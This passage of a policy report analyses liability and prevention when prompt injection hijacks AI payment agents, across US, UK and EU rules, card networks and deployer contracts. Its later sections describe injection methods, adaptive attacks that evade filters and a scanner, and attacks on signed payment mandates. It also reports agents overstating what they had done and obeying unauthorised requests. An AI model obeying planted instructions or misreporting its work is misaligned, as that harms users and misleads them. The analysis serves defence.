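An American firm facing the situation in the invoice example would have a weaker case than a household. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states have adopted in nearly identical form, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as requiring a code with each order. If the procedure is "commercially reasonable" and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even from an unauthorised order.

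The main exception would rarely help the firm, which would have to prove that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with its payments nor from anyone who had gained access to its payment systems. But the firm did entrust its payments to the deployer's agent, and the fraudster reached that agent through the firm's own inbox. The receiving bank is usually not liable either, because it may rely on the account number in the order unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

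The firm could still argue that the security procedure was not commercially reasonable for an account that software operates. The strength of this argument would depend on what the bank had offered. If the bank had offered to require a second approval for new payees and the firm turned it down to save time, a court would probably side with the bank. Article 4A therefore gives banks a reason to offer such checks and firms a reason to accept them.

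### Britain's two refund routes

Under British law, the owner of the small business has two ways to recover the £900. One is the refund for unauthorised payments under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The other, if the owner did consent to the payment, is the mandatory refund for APP fraud. The business is small enough to qualify for either.

A payer can consent to payments in advance without approving each one, so the bank can argue that the owner consented to everything the agent did within the £1,000 limit. The weakness in that argument, according to Pinsent Masons, is that someone who gives an agent a budget of, say, £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single payment. RUSI's commentary suggests that the scope of the permission should matter, since authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than discretion to choose whom to pay.

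On that view, an owner who restricted the agent to known accounts would have a strong claim that the £900 payment was unauthorised. The owner in the example set only a spending limit, which makes the claim weaker. Owners would therefore have a fairly good incentive to restrict their agents, because the same restriction that prevents many thefts would also improve their chance of a refund. But the deployer usually applies these restrictions inside its own product, so a bank could have to refund a payment that broke a limit it had never seen.

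The APP route has a different problem, which is that the owner may not have been deceived. The rule covers payments where a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to someone the consumer did not intend to pay. The owner never read the hidden text and made no decision because of it. The owner's lawyer could argue that the fraudster deceived the business through its software, much as a forged letter might deceive a business through its bookkeeper. Parliament accepted a version of this idea for criminal law in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a false statement submitted to a machine can count as fraud. The refund rules don't address whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its owner.

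A bank could try to argue first that the owner authorised the payment and then that the fraudster deceived no one. The table shows what each classification would mean for the £900, ignoring the small deductions the rules allow.

| Classification | Sending bank | Receiving bank | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | £900 | £0 | £0 |
| APP fraud | £450 | £450 | £0 |
| Authorised payment that is not APP fraud | £0 | £0 | £900 |

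The first two rows are equally good for the business, but only the APP rule makes the receiving bank pay. If courts treat hijacked payments as unauthorised, receiving banks will have less reason to look for the mule accounts that take in the stolen money.

The deployer might also have to pay. Some companies that connect to bank accounts are payment initiation service providers, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses to send payment orders with the customer's explicit consent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says such a provider would remain responsible for its systems' actions, though it is unclear who "initiated" a payment that an agent decided to make. If the payment was unauthorised and the provider was at fault, the bank must refund the customer first and can then recover the money from the provider. This arrangement would not cover a deployer that only uses the customer's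 login, unless the FCA decided it needed a licence too.

The British and EU rules on strong customer authentication add more doubt because, as Freshfields points out, none of them explicitly addresses payments that software initiates. One practical solution is to have the user authenticate once, then give the agent a token that records this and works only for a limited time and purpose. If a regulator decided this was inadequate, banks would find it much harder to make users bear the losses from unauthorised payments.

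British officials have acknowledged the problem but not resolved it. In July 2026, HM Treasury published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). According to the law firm Linklaters, it seeks views on how consent and authentication standards, and liability for unauthorised payments, need to change for agents. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) counts payments that follow manipulated online content among the hardest cases, because the agent may stay within a broad permission and still do something the user did not reasonably expect.

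The FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator told firms to consider whether they should accept payment instructions from agents and what liabilities could follow. It also warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them from authorisation. These expectations leave each bank to estimate its own exposure, and a cautious bank might refuse agents.

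### The European Union

EU rules on unauthorised payments resemble Britain's, which came from the same directive, PSD2. Customers must take "all reasonable steps" to protect their security credentials, and the law firm Ashurst says banks' contracts usually restrict sharing them. A user who typed a banking password into an agent could therefore be found grossly negligent and lose the refund, even after showing that the payment was unauthorised. Ashurst suggests that deployers design their products so that the agent never receives the credentials.

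The EU has no general equivalent of Britain's APP refund rule. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but it does not yet apply. The agreed terms require banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster impersonating their bank. This requirement would not cover payment of a fake supplier invoice, whether the invoice fooled the owner or the agent.

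The new Product Liability Directive almost certainly gives victims no claim against the deployer or the model provider for money stolen through a bank transfer, because the theft causes pure economic loss. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, so manufacturers are liable for defective software. But it compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes, and its preamble says that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. Companies cannot claim under it. National contract and negligence law may still allow a claim.

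### What card networks promise

Card networks can change their rules faster than legislatures can. All four global networks have launched frameworks for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. In Goodwin's summary of the rules, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records. Mastercard issues tokens that tie a particular agent to a particular customer's account.

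These measures mostly establish which agent placed an order and for whom. They should stop many impostors, but a registered agent keeps its valid token after an attacker hijacks it. Visa's requirement to enforce limits is more useful against prompt injection, provided the deployer applies the limits outside the model, where hidden text can't change them. A deployer that follows the rules will probably avoid network fines, but Goodwin's lawyers warn that users could still sue it for exceeding the authority they gave it.

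In April 2026, American Express went further and promised to cover some losses (Fortune, 2026). According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, "in the future" the company "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error". The protection will cover only US credit cards and agents registered with the company, and only if the agent has sent American Express a record, authenticated by the customer, of what the customer wanted.

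American Express's terms count a transaction as an eligible error if "the purchase deviates from the Card Member-authenticated purchase intent", whatever the cause, though they do not mention hijacking. If a customer asked an agent to buy printer paper and the hijacked agent bought a laptop for a fraudster, the purchase would seem to qualify. American Express will first require the customer to attempt a return "where possible", but the customer could not return a laptop that the fraudster had.

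Other conditions could defeat a claim. American Express may refuse cover where the customer's intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Someone who asked for the best laptop under $1,000 and received a worthless one from a fraudulent shop might get nothing. The company can also change the terms at any time. It has not said whether it would absorb the losses it covers or recover them from merchants or deployers. This matters more for security than the promise to customers, because absorbing the losses would give the company a strong reason to register only agents that resist attack.

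Card issuers are restricting agents they do not control. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, warned in October of "rogue agents" and a "liability transfer", according to RUSI. In late November, American Express told customers that an agent that signs in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", as quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). An issuer that blocks agents loses some business but avoids a potential loss of unknown size. Blocking also pushes users towards agents that use tokens and limits, which are probably safer, although issuers may also have commercial reasons to prefer their own partners.

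### What users accept from agent companies

When neither a bank nor a merchant has to pay, the user can only bring a claim against the deployer, the company that supplies the agent. Goodwin's lawyers think most of the legal risk lies in such claims, because payment statutes barely cover disputes between users and deployers. The outcome would depend on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it, and what records survive.

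The deployer writes the contract, and users rarely read it. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that most online tools have arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker and restrict class actions. Experts at its symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims under these terms or could negotiate better ones.

Software companies also commonly cap their liability, often at the customer's recent fees. Suppose a deployer charges £20 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees. Even after admitting fault, it would owe the small business at most £240 of the £900, just over a quarter of the loss. It would therefore reject many precautions that cost less than the thefts they prevent. British and EU consumer law can invalidate unfair terms in contracts with individuals, but businesses have less protection.

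Goodwin's lawyers say big merchants can negotiate contracts that make the agent platform accept the risk of disputed orders, but small merchants usually lack the bargaining power. Freshfields advises banks to consider similar agreements with agent developers. Ashfords warns that every company in the chain may call itself a mere technical intermediary, so that "every contract points elsewhere" when a user looks for someone to take responsibility.

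American officials have done little to fill the gap. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and had not indicated that they soon would. In June, a witness from the Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, told a member of Congress that the questions were "just beginning to be investigated and considered" (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). An enforcement attorney from New York argued in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026), but no American payment statute requires this. As of October 2025, courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

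### The likely payer under each set of rules

| Regime | Likely payer | Main point in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer transfers and debit cards (Regulation E) | User; often the merchant for card purchases | Whether the fraudster, rather than the user or deployer, initiated the payment |
| US credit cards (Regulation Z and network rules) | Merchant, through a chargeback | Whether a hijacked agent has apparent authority |
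| US business accounts and wire transfers (Article 4A) | User | Whether the security procedure was commercially reasonable |
| UK bank transfers | User, if the agent could choose payees; otherwise the sending bank | What the user consented to, and whether deceiving software counts as deceiving a consumer |
| EU bank transfers (PSD2) | User, if the agent could choose payees or the user shared a password | What the user consented to, and whether sharing access was grossly negligent |
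| EU Product Liability Directive | User, because stolen money is not covered | Whether national law allows another claim |
| American Express protection for agent purchases | American Express, once the protection begins | Whether "agent error" includes hijacking, and whether the company will pass on the cost |
| Agent companies' terms | User, for most of the loss | Whether a court would enforce the limits on liability |

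## Which party can prevent a hijacked payment most cheaply?

The deployer is probably the least-cost avoider for attacks that change who gets paid or how much. A simple rule in its software, such as refusing to pay an account the user has not approved, still works after hidden text has fooled the model. The least-cost avoider is less clear for attacks that mislead an agent about what to buy. Model providers, users, banks and merchants can also stop some payments that a deployer would miss, but there is little evidence on what all these precautions cost.

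### How often hidden instructions still work

A model provider can train a model to ignore instructions in outside content. AI companies report how well this works in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as an invoice (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

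A fraudster can exploit a failure rate of 2.87% by trying repeatedly, because emailing an invoice costs almost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, a fraudster who sent 100 invoices would have a 95% chance of fooling the model at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack tends to resist similar ones. VentureBeat describes tests on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% by the 24th. Additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

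Newer models are not better on every test. Anthropic reports in the system card for its June models that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic applies the same assessment to Fable 5, the version on general sale. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same document that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.41% on Fable 5 and 2.09% on the older Opus 4.8 under adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing what fails.

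*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) is the best independent comparison of many models. Lia and Dipta gave 16 models everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, including email, shopping and the payment app Venmo, and planted text that asked for something outside the task. One planted message asked the agent to send $80 to a different Venmo account. When such text reached the agent, the models followed it in 19.5% of runs on average. The table shows the range of their results beside the companies' figures, including those that NeuralTrust, a security vendor, took from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6.

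| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Harder attacks through search and software tools | 5% to 10% | NeuralTrust |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, single attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed text in simulated apps | 0% | Lia and Dipta |
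| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed text in simulated apps | 1% | Lia and Dipta |
| GLM-5 | Fixed text in simulated apps | 33% | Lia and Dipta |

A deployer can therefore reduce its risk considerably by choosing a better model. But the models were much worse at refusing instructions from real people who had no authority over the task, such as a friend of the user who emails to ask for a different password. They followed such instructions in 46.2% of runs, and even Fable 5.1 followed them in 37%. They obeyed about as often when asked to move money as when asked to change something reversible.

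### Can training close the gap?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that training cannot eliminate prompt injection, because whether an instruction is legitimate often depends on facts the model can't observe. Suppose an agent receives an email, written by either a regular supplier or a fraudster, saying that the supplier has changed banks. If everything the agent can observe is identical in the two cases, it will pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then refuses the genuine supplier with probability 1 − *p* and pays the fraudster with probability *p*, so training that lowers one error rate raises the other.

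Their experiments show how much a plausible context matters. They gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that authorised it only to read messages, then had the same model write emails to trick the assistant into sending a reply. Fixed emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. When the attacking model could revise its emails after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. An attack success rate of 0% with fixed text, like Fable 5.1's, is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a persistent attacker.

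As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, the argument applies only when the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, and that depends on what it can verify. A change of bank details is fairly easy to verify, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. Models can also learn to check. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested shopping agents with false claims about products, and Claude Opus 5 gave in only 1.2% of the time. Instead, it checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third product, or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

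The 96.7% figure also comes from models that are no longer the best available, and from sending emails rather than money, so it doesn't measure the success rate against a current payment agent. But the same reasoning applies to any model that must decide from text alone, and training can't supply the missing phone call. The deployer can build that call into its product because it controls what happens between the model's output and the payment order.

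### Limits that do not depend on the model

A deployer can restrict which tools an agent may use, whom it may pay and how much, and can ask the user to confirm. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested such precautions on real failures. They collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents, rebuilt 96 of them as offline simulations, and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek through each. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. When the researchers removed only the feature that the report blamed, harm fell to 1% of runs or less.

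The researchers then added defences suggested by the reports or the companies' own fixes. The table pools the results for all five models. The last column shows the results after the researchers adapted the scenario to get around the defence.

| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
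| Fixed checks, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Fixed checks failed mostly when they looked for an action in a particular form and the adapted version took the same action in a different form. A list of approved bank accounts should be harder to get around, since the fraudster would need an account on the list. Louck and colleagues' shopping tests support this, where a list of permitted payees blocked all 634 redirected payments. A price ceiling set at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated payments but let through all 597 carts with unwanted extra items, because their totals had not changed.

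Data tracking could stop the £900 payment without a list. The deployer's software would record that the new account number came from an email and refuse to put it into a payment order until someone verified it.

The main drawback of these limits is lost convenience. With user confirmation, one OpenAI model completed 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 when it had no defence. Data tracking let most tasks finish. A payee list would rarely inconvenience a firm that pays the same 20 suppliers every month, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that searches the web for the cheapest printer. The deployer's advantage is therefore clearest for invoices and other regular bills.

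Deployers can also control which outside components an agent uses. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, malicious plug-ins that the agent installed at the user's request caused harm in 49% to 73% of runs, depending on the model, more than any other type of failure. One simulated tool changed after the user approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the software recognised the tool by name, and in none of 16 when it checked that the tool's description had not changed.

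### Most reported harm had no attacker

Of the 72 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that caused real harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. In most of the others, an agent did what its task seemed to require and missed an ordinary danger, such as a test database that was also the live one. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injections.

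Hijacked payments may not stay rare. The catalogue contains only publicly reported incidents, and a small theft through a hijacked agent may look like any other fraud. Just ten of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication involved payments or trading. Agents still handle little money, so criminals have had little reason to target them.

The finding does support precautions that work whether or not anyone is attacking. A payment limit will stop an agent from mistakenly paying £9,000 instead of £90, but a filter for hidden instructions won't. Warnings at the right moment may also help. In the simulations where models failed most often, they caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs. When a note after each step described the danger and its consequence, harm fell to 62% of runs or fewer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest at 1 of 40. A note that mentioned only the danger was less effective. A deployer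 could tell the agent, just before it pays, that the account is new and the money may be impossible to recover.

### What users can do

A user can tell an agent in one sentence what it must not do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that contained a request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

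These emails contained no deliberate attack, though. Written rules are also unreliable. In ROGUE-AI's hardest simulations, agents caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs even when the user's message restated the rule they were about to break. A limit is safer when the deployer's software enforces it, so the cheapest way for a user to help is often to choose a setting that the deployer has provided.

Checking each payment takes more effort, and the agent's own summary is unreliable. When Lia and Dipta combined injected text with three other everyday problems, the agent overstated what it had done in 61.4% of runs. A user would do better to check the bank's record, but even that might not catch the £900 invoice, which shows a familiar supplier and a plausible amount. The simulated user in ROGUE-AI approved only what the task called for. A busy owner facing the twentieth confirmation of the week would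 probably do worse.

### What banks and merchants can do

Banks can check whether the payee's name matches the account, delay suspicious transfers and look for mule accounts. The name check should flag a fraudster's account that isn't in the supplier's name. But the bank would send its warning to the deployer's software, so the warning helps only if the software stops the payment or alerts the owner. A delay achieves little unless someone uses the time to investigate.

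Unlike any deployer, the receiving bank can see money arriving from many victims and leaving within minutes, whether people or agents sent it. British payment firms already expanded their monitoring for this pattern when they had to refund tricked customers, so extending it to payments by agents may cost relatively little. However, the evidence that this monitoring reduces losses comes from fraud against people, so it applies only indirectly to hijacked agents.

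Merchants and online marketplaces can remove hostile text from listings and reviews, which protects every agent that reads the page. But a dishonest merchant won't want to, and the invoice in the example never appears on a merchant's page. Automatic filters also miss many attacks. Louck and colleagues built a scanner for product descriptions, but attackers who could see its verdicts got 79% of their cart-altering instructions past it by rewriting them. The scanner also wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a stress test. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection filters on emails that made false claims of authority instead of giving obvious commands, and the filters did roughly as well as guessing.

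Marketplace operators have a better option, since they can expel dishonest sellers and forbid misleading bundles. Doing so requires staff and evidence, and operators might not act until some agents have already bought the goods.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do by using signed mandates, which record what a user allowed. The original version had an Intent Mandate for the user's request, a Cart Mandate for the chosen goods and a Payment Mandate for the payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, released in April 2026, which has a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

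Suppose a user wants two boxes of printer paper for under £40 and won't be there when the agent buys them.

1. A secure screen, which no language model controls, shows the user the limits. The user approves them, creating open mandates that also name the agent's cryptographic key.
2. The agent chooses the paper, and the merchant signs the final order.
3. The agent creates closed mandates for that order and signs them with its key.
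4. The merchant and the wallet provider, which holds the user's payment details, check the signatures and the limits. They also check that both closed mandates contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed order. Changing the order changes the hash, so the mandates would no longer match.

If the user is present, there is no need for open mandates, and the user approves the closed ones directly.

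The signatures prove that the holder of each key approved these exact details and that nobody altered them afterwards. The open mandates also prove what limits the user set. Neither covers the product descriptions, search results and messages that the agent read before choosing. If a merchant's false claim persuades the agent to buy paper at £38 when equally good paper cost £20, every signature is still valid and the purchase is still within the limit.

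AP2's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" in their security document and tell developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the limits to cap the loss, and a limit on total spending would stop the ten £900 invoices that a limit per payment lets through. But the limits work only if someone fills them in. Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases made with the user present left them empty, while the sample for purchases made with the user absent included a payee list and a price range.

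### How well the proposed fixes work

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) reports an early test of prompt injection against AP2. Hidden instructions in a product description put the attacker's product first in all ten trials, and a malicious user obtained another customer's data in two of ten. The test used one model and one shopping request, so the success rates mean little, but the signatures remained valid throughout.

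Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on AP2's sample agent, using its default Gemini models or their successors. Text from a dishonest merchant made the agent look up another customer's payment details in 90% of trials and produce a cart that did not match the listing in 56%. False product claims that contained no instructions steered the agent to a more expensive item in 73.3%. The researchers had refined the wording over several rounds to reach these rates; their earliest attempts at the data lookup worked 32% of the time.

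False claims worked on all 17 Google models that researchers tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Google's consumer assistant rejected one such claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all 12 trials when the assistant read it on a web page.

The proposed defence ties each lookup of payment details to the logged-in customer and compares the cart with the listing the agent saw. In tests, it blocked the malicious data lookups and every kind of altered cart, with no false alarms. It runs on an ordinary laptop processor and doesn't need another AI model, so it should be cheap to operate. But it accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false claims, because each contained a real product at its advertised price.

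For those cases, the researchers added a rule that requires the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. The rule flagged all 68 cases. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of premium products where the user had given no budget, but none of the eight where the user had given one. Stating a budget is therefore an easy precaution, although a dishonest merchant could still promote a bad product at the lowest price. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, and other attackers may find gaps.

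An attacker might exploit some weaknesses in AP2 without fooling a model, for example by reusing a valid mandate or redirecting it to another merchant. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a paper by eBay researchers, presents a check that accepts each mandate only once and only for its intended purpose. In simulations, the check stopped every such attack, while AP2's standard checks stopped none. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per payment at 10,000 payments a second. Version 0.2 of AP2 has since added its own defences against reuse.

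Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to the newer version and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five setups. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because no complete public AP2 service existed. They too conclude that if someone manipulates what the agent reads before a purchase, valid signatures do not ensure that the purchase is what the user wanted.

### The cheapest precaution for each attack

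| Attack | Probable least-cost avoider | Precaution | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text changes the payee | Deployer | Approve or verify new accounts | Fairly strong for regular bills, weaker for shopping |
| Hidden text raises the price or adds items | Deployer or payment processor | Compare the cart with the listing | Fairly strong, but mostly from one team |
| A real contact asks for an unauthorised change | Deployer | Ask the user before changing the payee or amount | Moderate |
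| A plug-in is malicious or changes after approval | Deployer | Vet plug-ins and recheck them at each use | Moderate |
| Text exposes another customer's payment details | Wallet provider | Tie each lookup to the logged-in customer | Strong |
| An attacker reuses a signed mandate | Payment processor | Accept each mandate once | Strong in simulations |
| False claims steer the agent to a worse product | Unclear | Better models, user budgets, marketplace rules | Weak |

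There is better evidence about which defenses work than about what they cost. Researchers measured computing time, unfinished tasks and false alarms, but not what a deployer would spend on engineers and customer support, or how many customers would leave because of the extra steps. The costs in the earlier invented example are therefore still guesses. The tests do support the example's assumption that the deployer's check would prevent more redirected payments than a filter for hidden instructions.

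Model providers have one cost advantage that the tests don't measure. A single improvement in training can protect every product that uses the model, so its cost per payment may be tiny. Better training would also help against false claims, which a deployer's fixed checks do little to stop. If providers could make models resist nearly all adaptive attacks in every kind of content, they might become the least-cost avoider for shopping agents. For invoices, someone would still have to check whether the supplier had changed banks.

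## What if users bore the loss, or banks and merchants refunded them?

Deployers can probably prevent most hijacked payments more cheaply than anyone else, but payment rules usually put the loss on users, banks or merchants. Each option has a reasonable case behind it, but also gives somebody a reason to be careless. Banks and merchants that must pay may decide to refuse payments made by agents.

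### If users bear it

If users bore the loss, the owner in the invoice example would lose the whole £900. The best argument for this rule is that only the owner decides whether to use an agent and how much to let it do. Restricting the agent to regular suppliers, for example, would barely inconvenience the owner. Nobody else would pay for an owner's choice to leave the agent unrestricted, and nobody could falsely claim a refund.

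Owners who bear losses should also prefer agents that resist attack, and they could buy insurance. Wagman argues that once it is clear who bears a risk, companies can price and insure it. An insurer with thousands of customers could learn which agents attackers hijack most often and charge more to cover them.

Large American banks favour making users bear the loss. In October, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan warned of a "liability transfer", according to RUSI. He probably meant that customers who give an agent access to their accounts take on losses that the bank might otherwise have covered. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he warned that customers who authorise an outside agent to use their accounts are responsible for that decision.

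Other banks have put this in their contracts. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo has treated any instruction from an AI agent as the customer's own, without further checks, and under its terms customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK". This affects roughly 70 million digital customers, according to Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. Citi's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) describes similar warnings from JPMorgan and Bank of America. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers sign away its protections, so a court could decide that a transfer by a hijacked agent was unauthorised despite these terms.

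Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* compares making users bear the loss to lending a cousin the car keys and having to pay for the crash. Its objection is that most consumers don't fully understand the system they are trusting. People who lend a cousin their car usually have some idea how the cousin drives, but users know much less about their agents. Some models resist planted text far better than others, but a user may not know which model an agent runs on, and the deployer can change it overnight.

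Users won't learn much from experience either. In the earlier invented example, each user had a 2% chance per year of losing £900 to a hijacking. That is one hijacking every 50 years on average, or one every 100 years with an agent that was twice as safe. Few users would notice the difference, so a deployer that neglected security would lose few customers unless a theft made the news.

### Why people approve payments without reading them

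Making users liable works better if they check what the agent is about to do, but checking is rarely worth their time. Suppose the firm pays 20 invoices a month and the agent asks the owner to approve each one. If the agent has a 2% chance of being hijacked each year, about one request in 12,000 is fraudulent. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the owner spends 100 hours checking for every £900 theft caught, which saves £9 an hour. An owner who approves requests out of habit may be making a sensible choice, even if they bear the whole loss.

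The invented example therefore favoured user liability by assuming that a year of checking cost each user £15, or £7.50 an hour for the two hours needed to check 240 invoices. At £20 an hour, checking would cost £40 a year and save only £16.20. Users would stop checking, and all £180,000 of annual thefts would continue even though users bore the full loss.

Approval requests are more useful when they are rare. If the agent asked only about accounts it had never paid before, the owner might see six requests a year. About one in 300 would be fraudulent, and checking them would save £360 per hour spent. British payment firms similarly moved away from blanket warnings.

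However, the deployer decides when the agent asks for approval. A deployer that bears none of the loss may prefer to have the agent ask every time, because this is simple to build and lets the deployer say afterwards that the user approved the payment. Even a fingerprint or face scan, which ChatGPT Wallet requires for each purchase, is good evidence only that the right person approved the purchase, not that they read the details.

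### If banks refund it

If the owner's bank must refund the £900, it has a reason to look for thefts that no single customer could spot. Suppose a fraudster sends the same invoice to 50 of the bank's customers. After the first complaint, the bank can stop any of the other 49 payments it has not yet sent. The bank can also spread the cost. At the invented rate, refunds come to £18 a year per user, whereas losing £900 at once could leave a small business short of money for wages.

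Banks already have staff who handle disputed payments, and the Consumer Bankers Association expects many customers to turn to their banks for compensation when an agent goes wrong. The association also credits the 1978 refund law with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. A refund guarantee might similarly give people the confidence to use agents for payments. But the association warns that if agents multiply the number of payments, customer inquiries will grow in proportion.

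The main weakness of bank liability is that a bank sees the payment but not what the user told the agent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity in an account follows the user's wishes. In the invoice example, the bank sees £900 going to a new account, just as it would if the owner had found a new supplier. The deployer's logs would show the hidden text, but a deployer that owes nothing has little reason to keep those logs or hand them over.

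Refunds would also make others less careful. The owner might raise the agent's limit from £1,000 to £10,000 to avoid approving larger invoices by hand. In the invented example, a deployer that skipped its check would save £20,000 and cost the bank another £144,000 in refunds. The model provider would have no direct financial reason to pay for its filter. Users would stop caring which agent was safest, so a risky agent that was slightly cheaper or more convenient could take customers from a safe one.

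### How banks shut agents out

A bank that can't tell safe agents from risky ones can refuse them all. In the example, each user's agent costs the bank £18 a year in refunds, plus the cost of handling claims. If the bank earns less than that from letting the agent in, it will block the agent, even if the user would have paid £100 a year to keep it. The bank could charge users a fee instead, but it would overcharge those with safe agents unless it could tell which agents were safe. It would be better for the bank to admit only agents whose deployers check changes to bank details. This would cut its expected refunds to £3.60 per user a year, and the £14.40 saved is far more than the £2 the check costs.

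Large American financial firms are already restricting outside agents, even though it is far from clear that they would have to refund the losses. Dimon said in October that admitting any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes similar policies. The table also includes the broker Charles Schwab, whose plans 财联社 reported.

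| Firm | Restriction on outside agents | What it allows or prefers |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Blocks agents that use customers' login details | Data sharing through open banking providers |
| Citi | Does not let agents log in or make transactions | Read-only access through some open banking providers |
| Bank of America | Limits access to deposits while it works out who is liable | A person approves money leaving the account |
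| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents from logging in | Planned access to balances and research, but no transfers |

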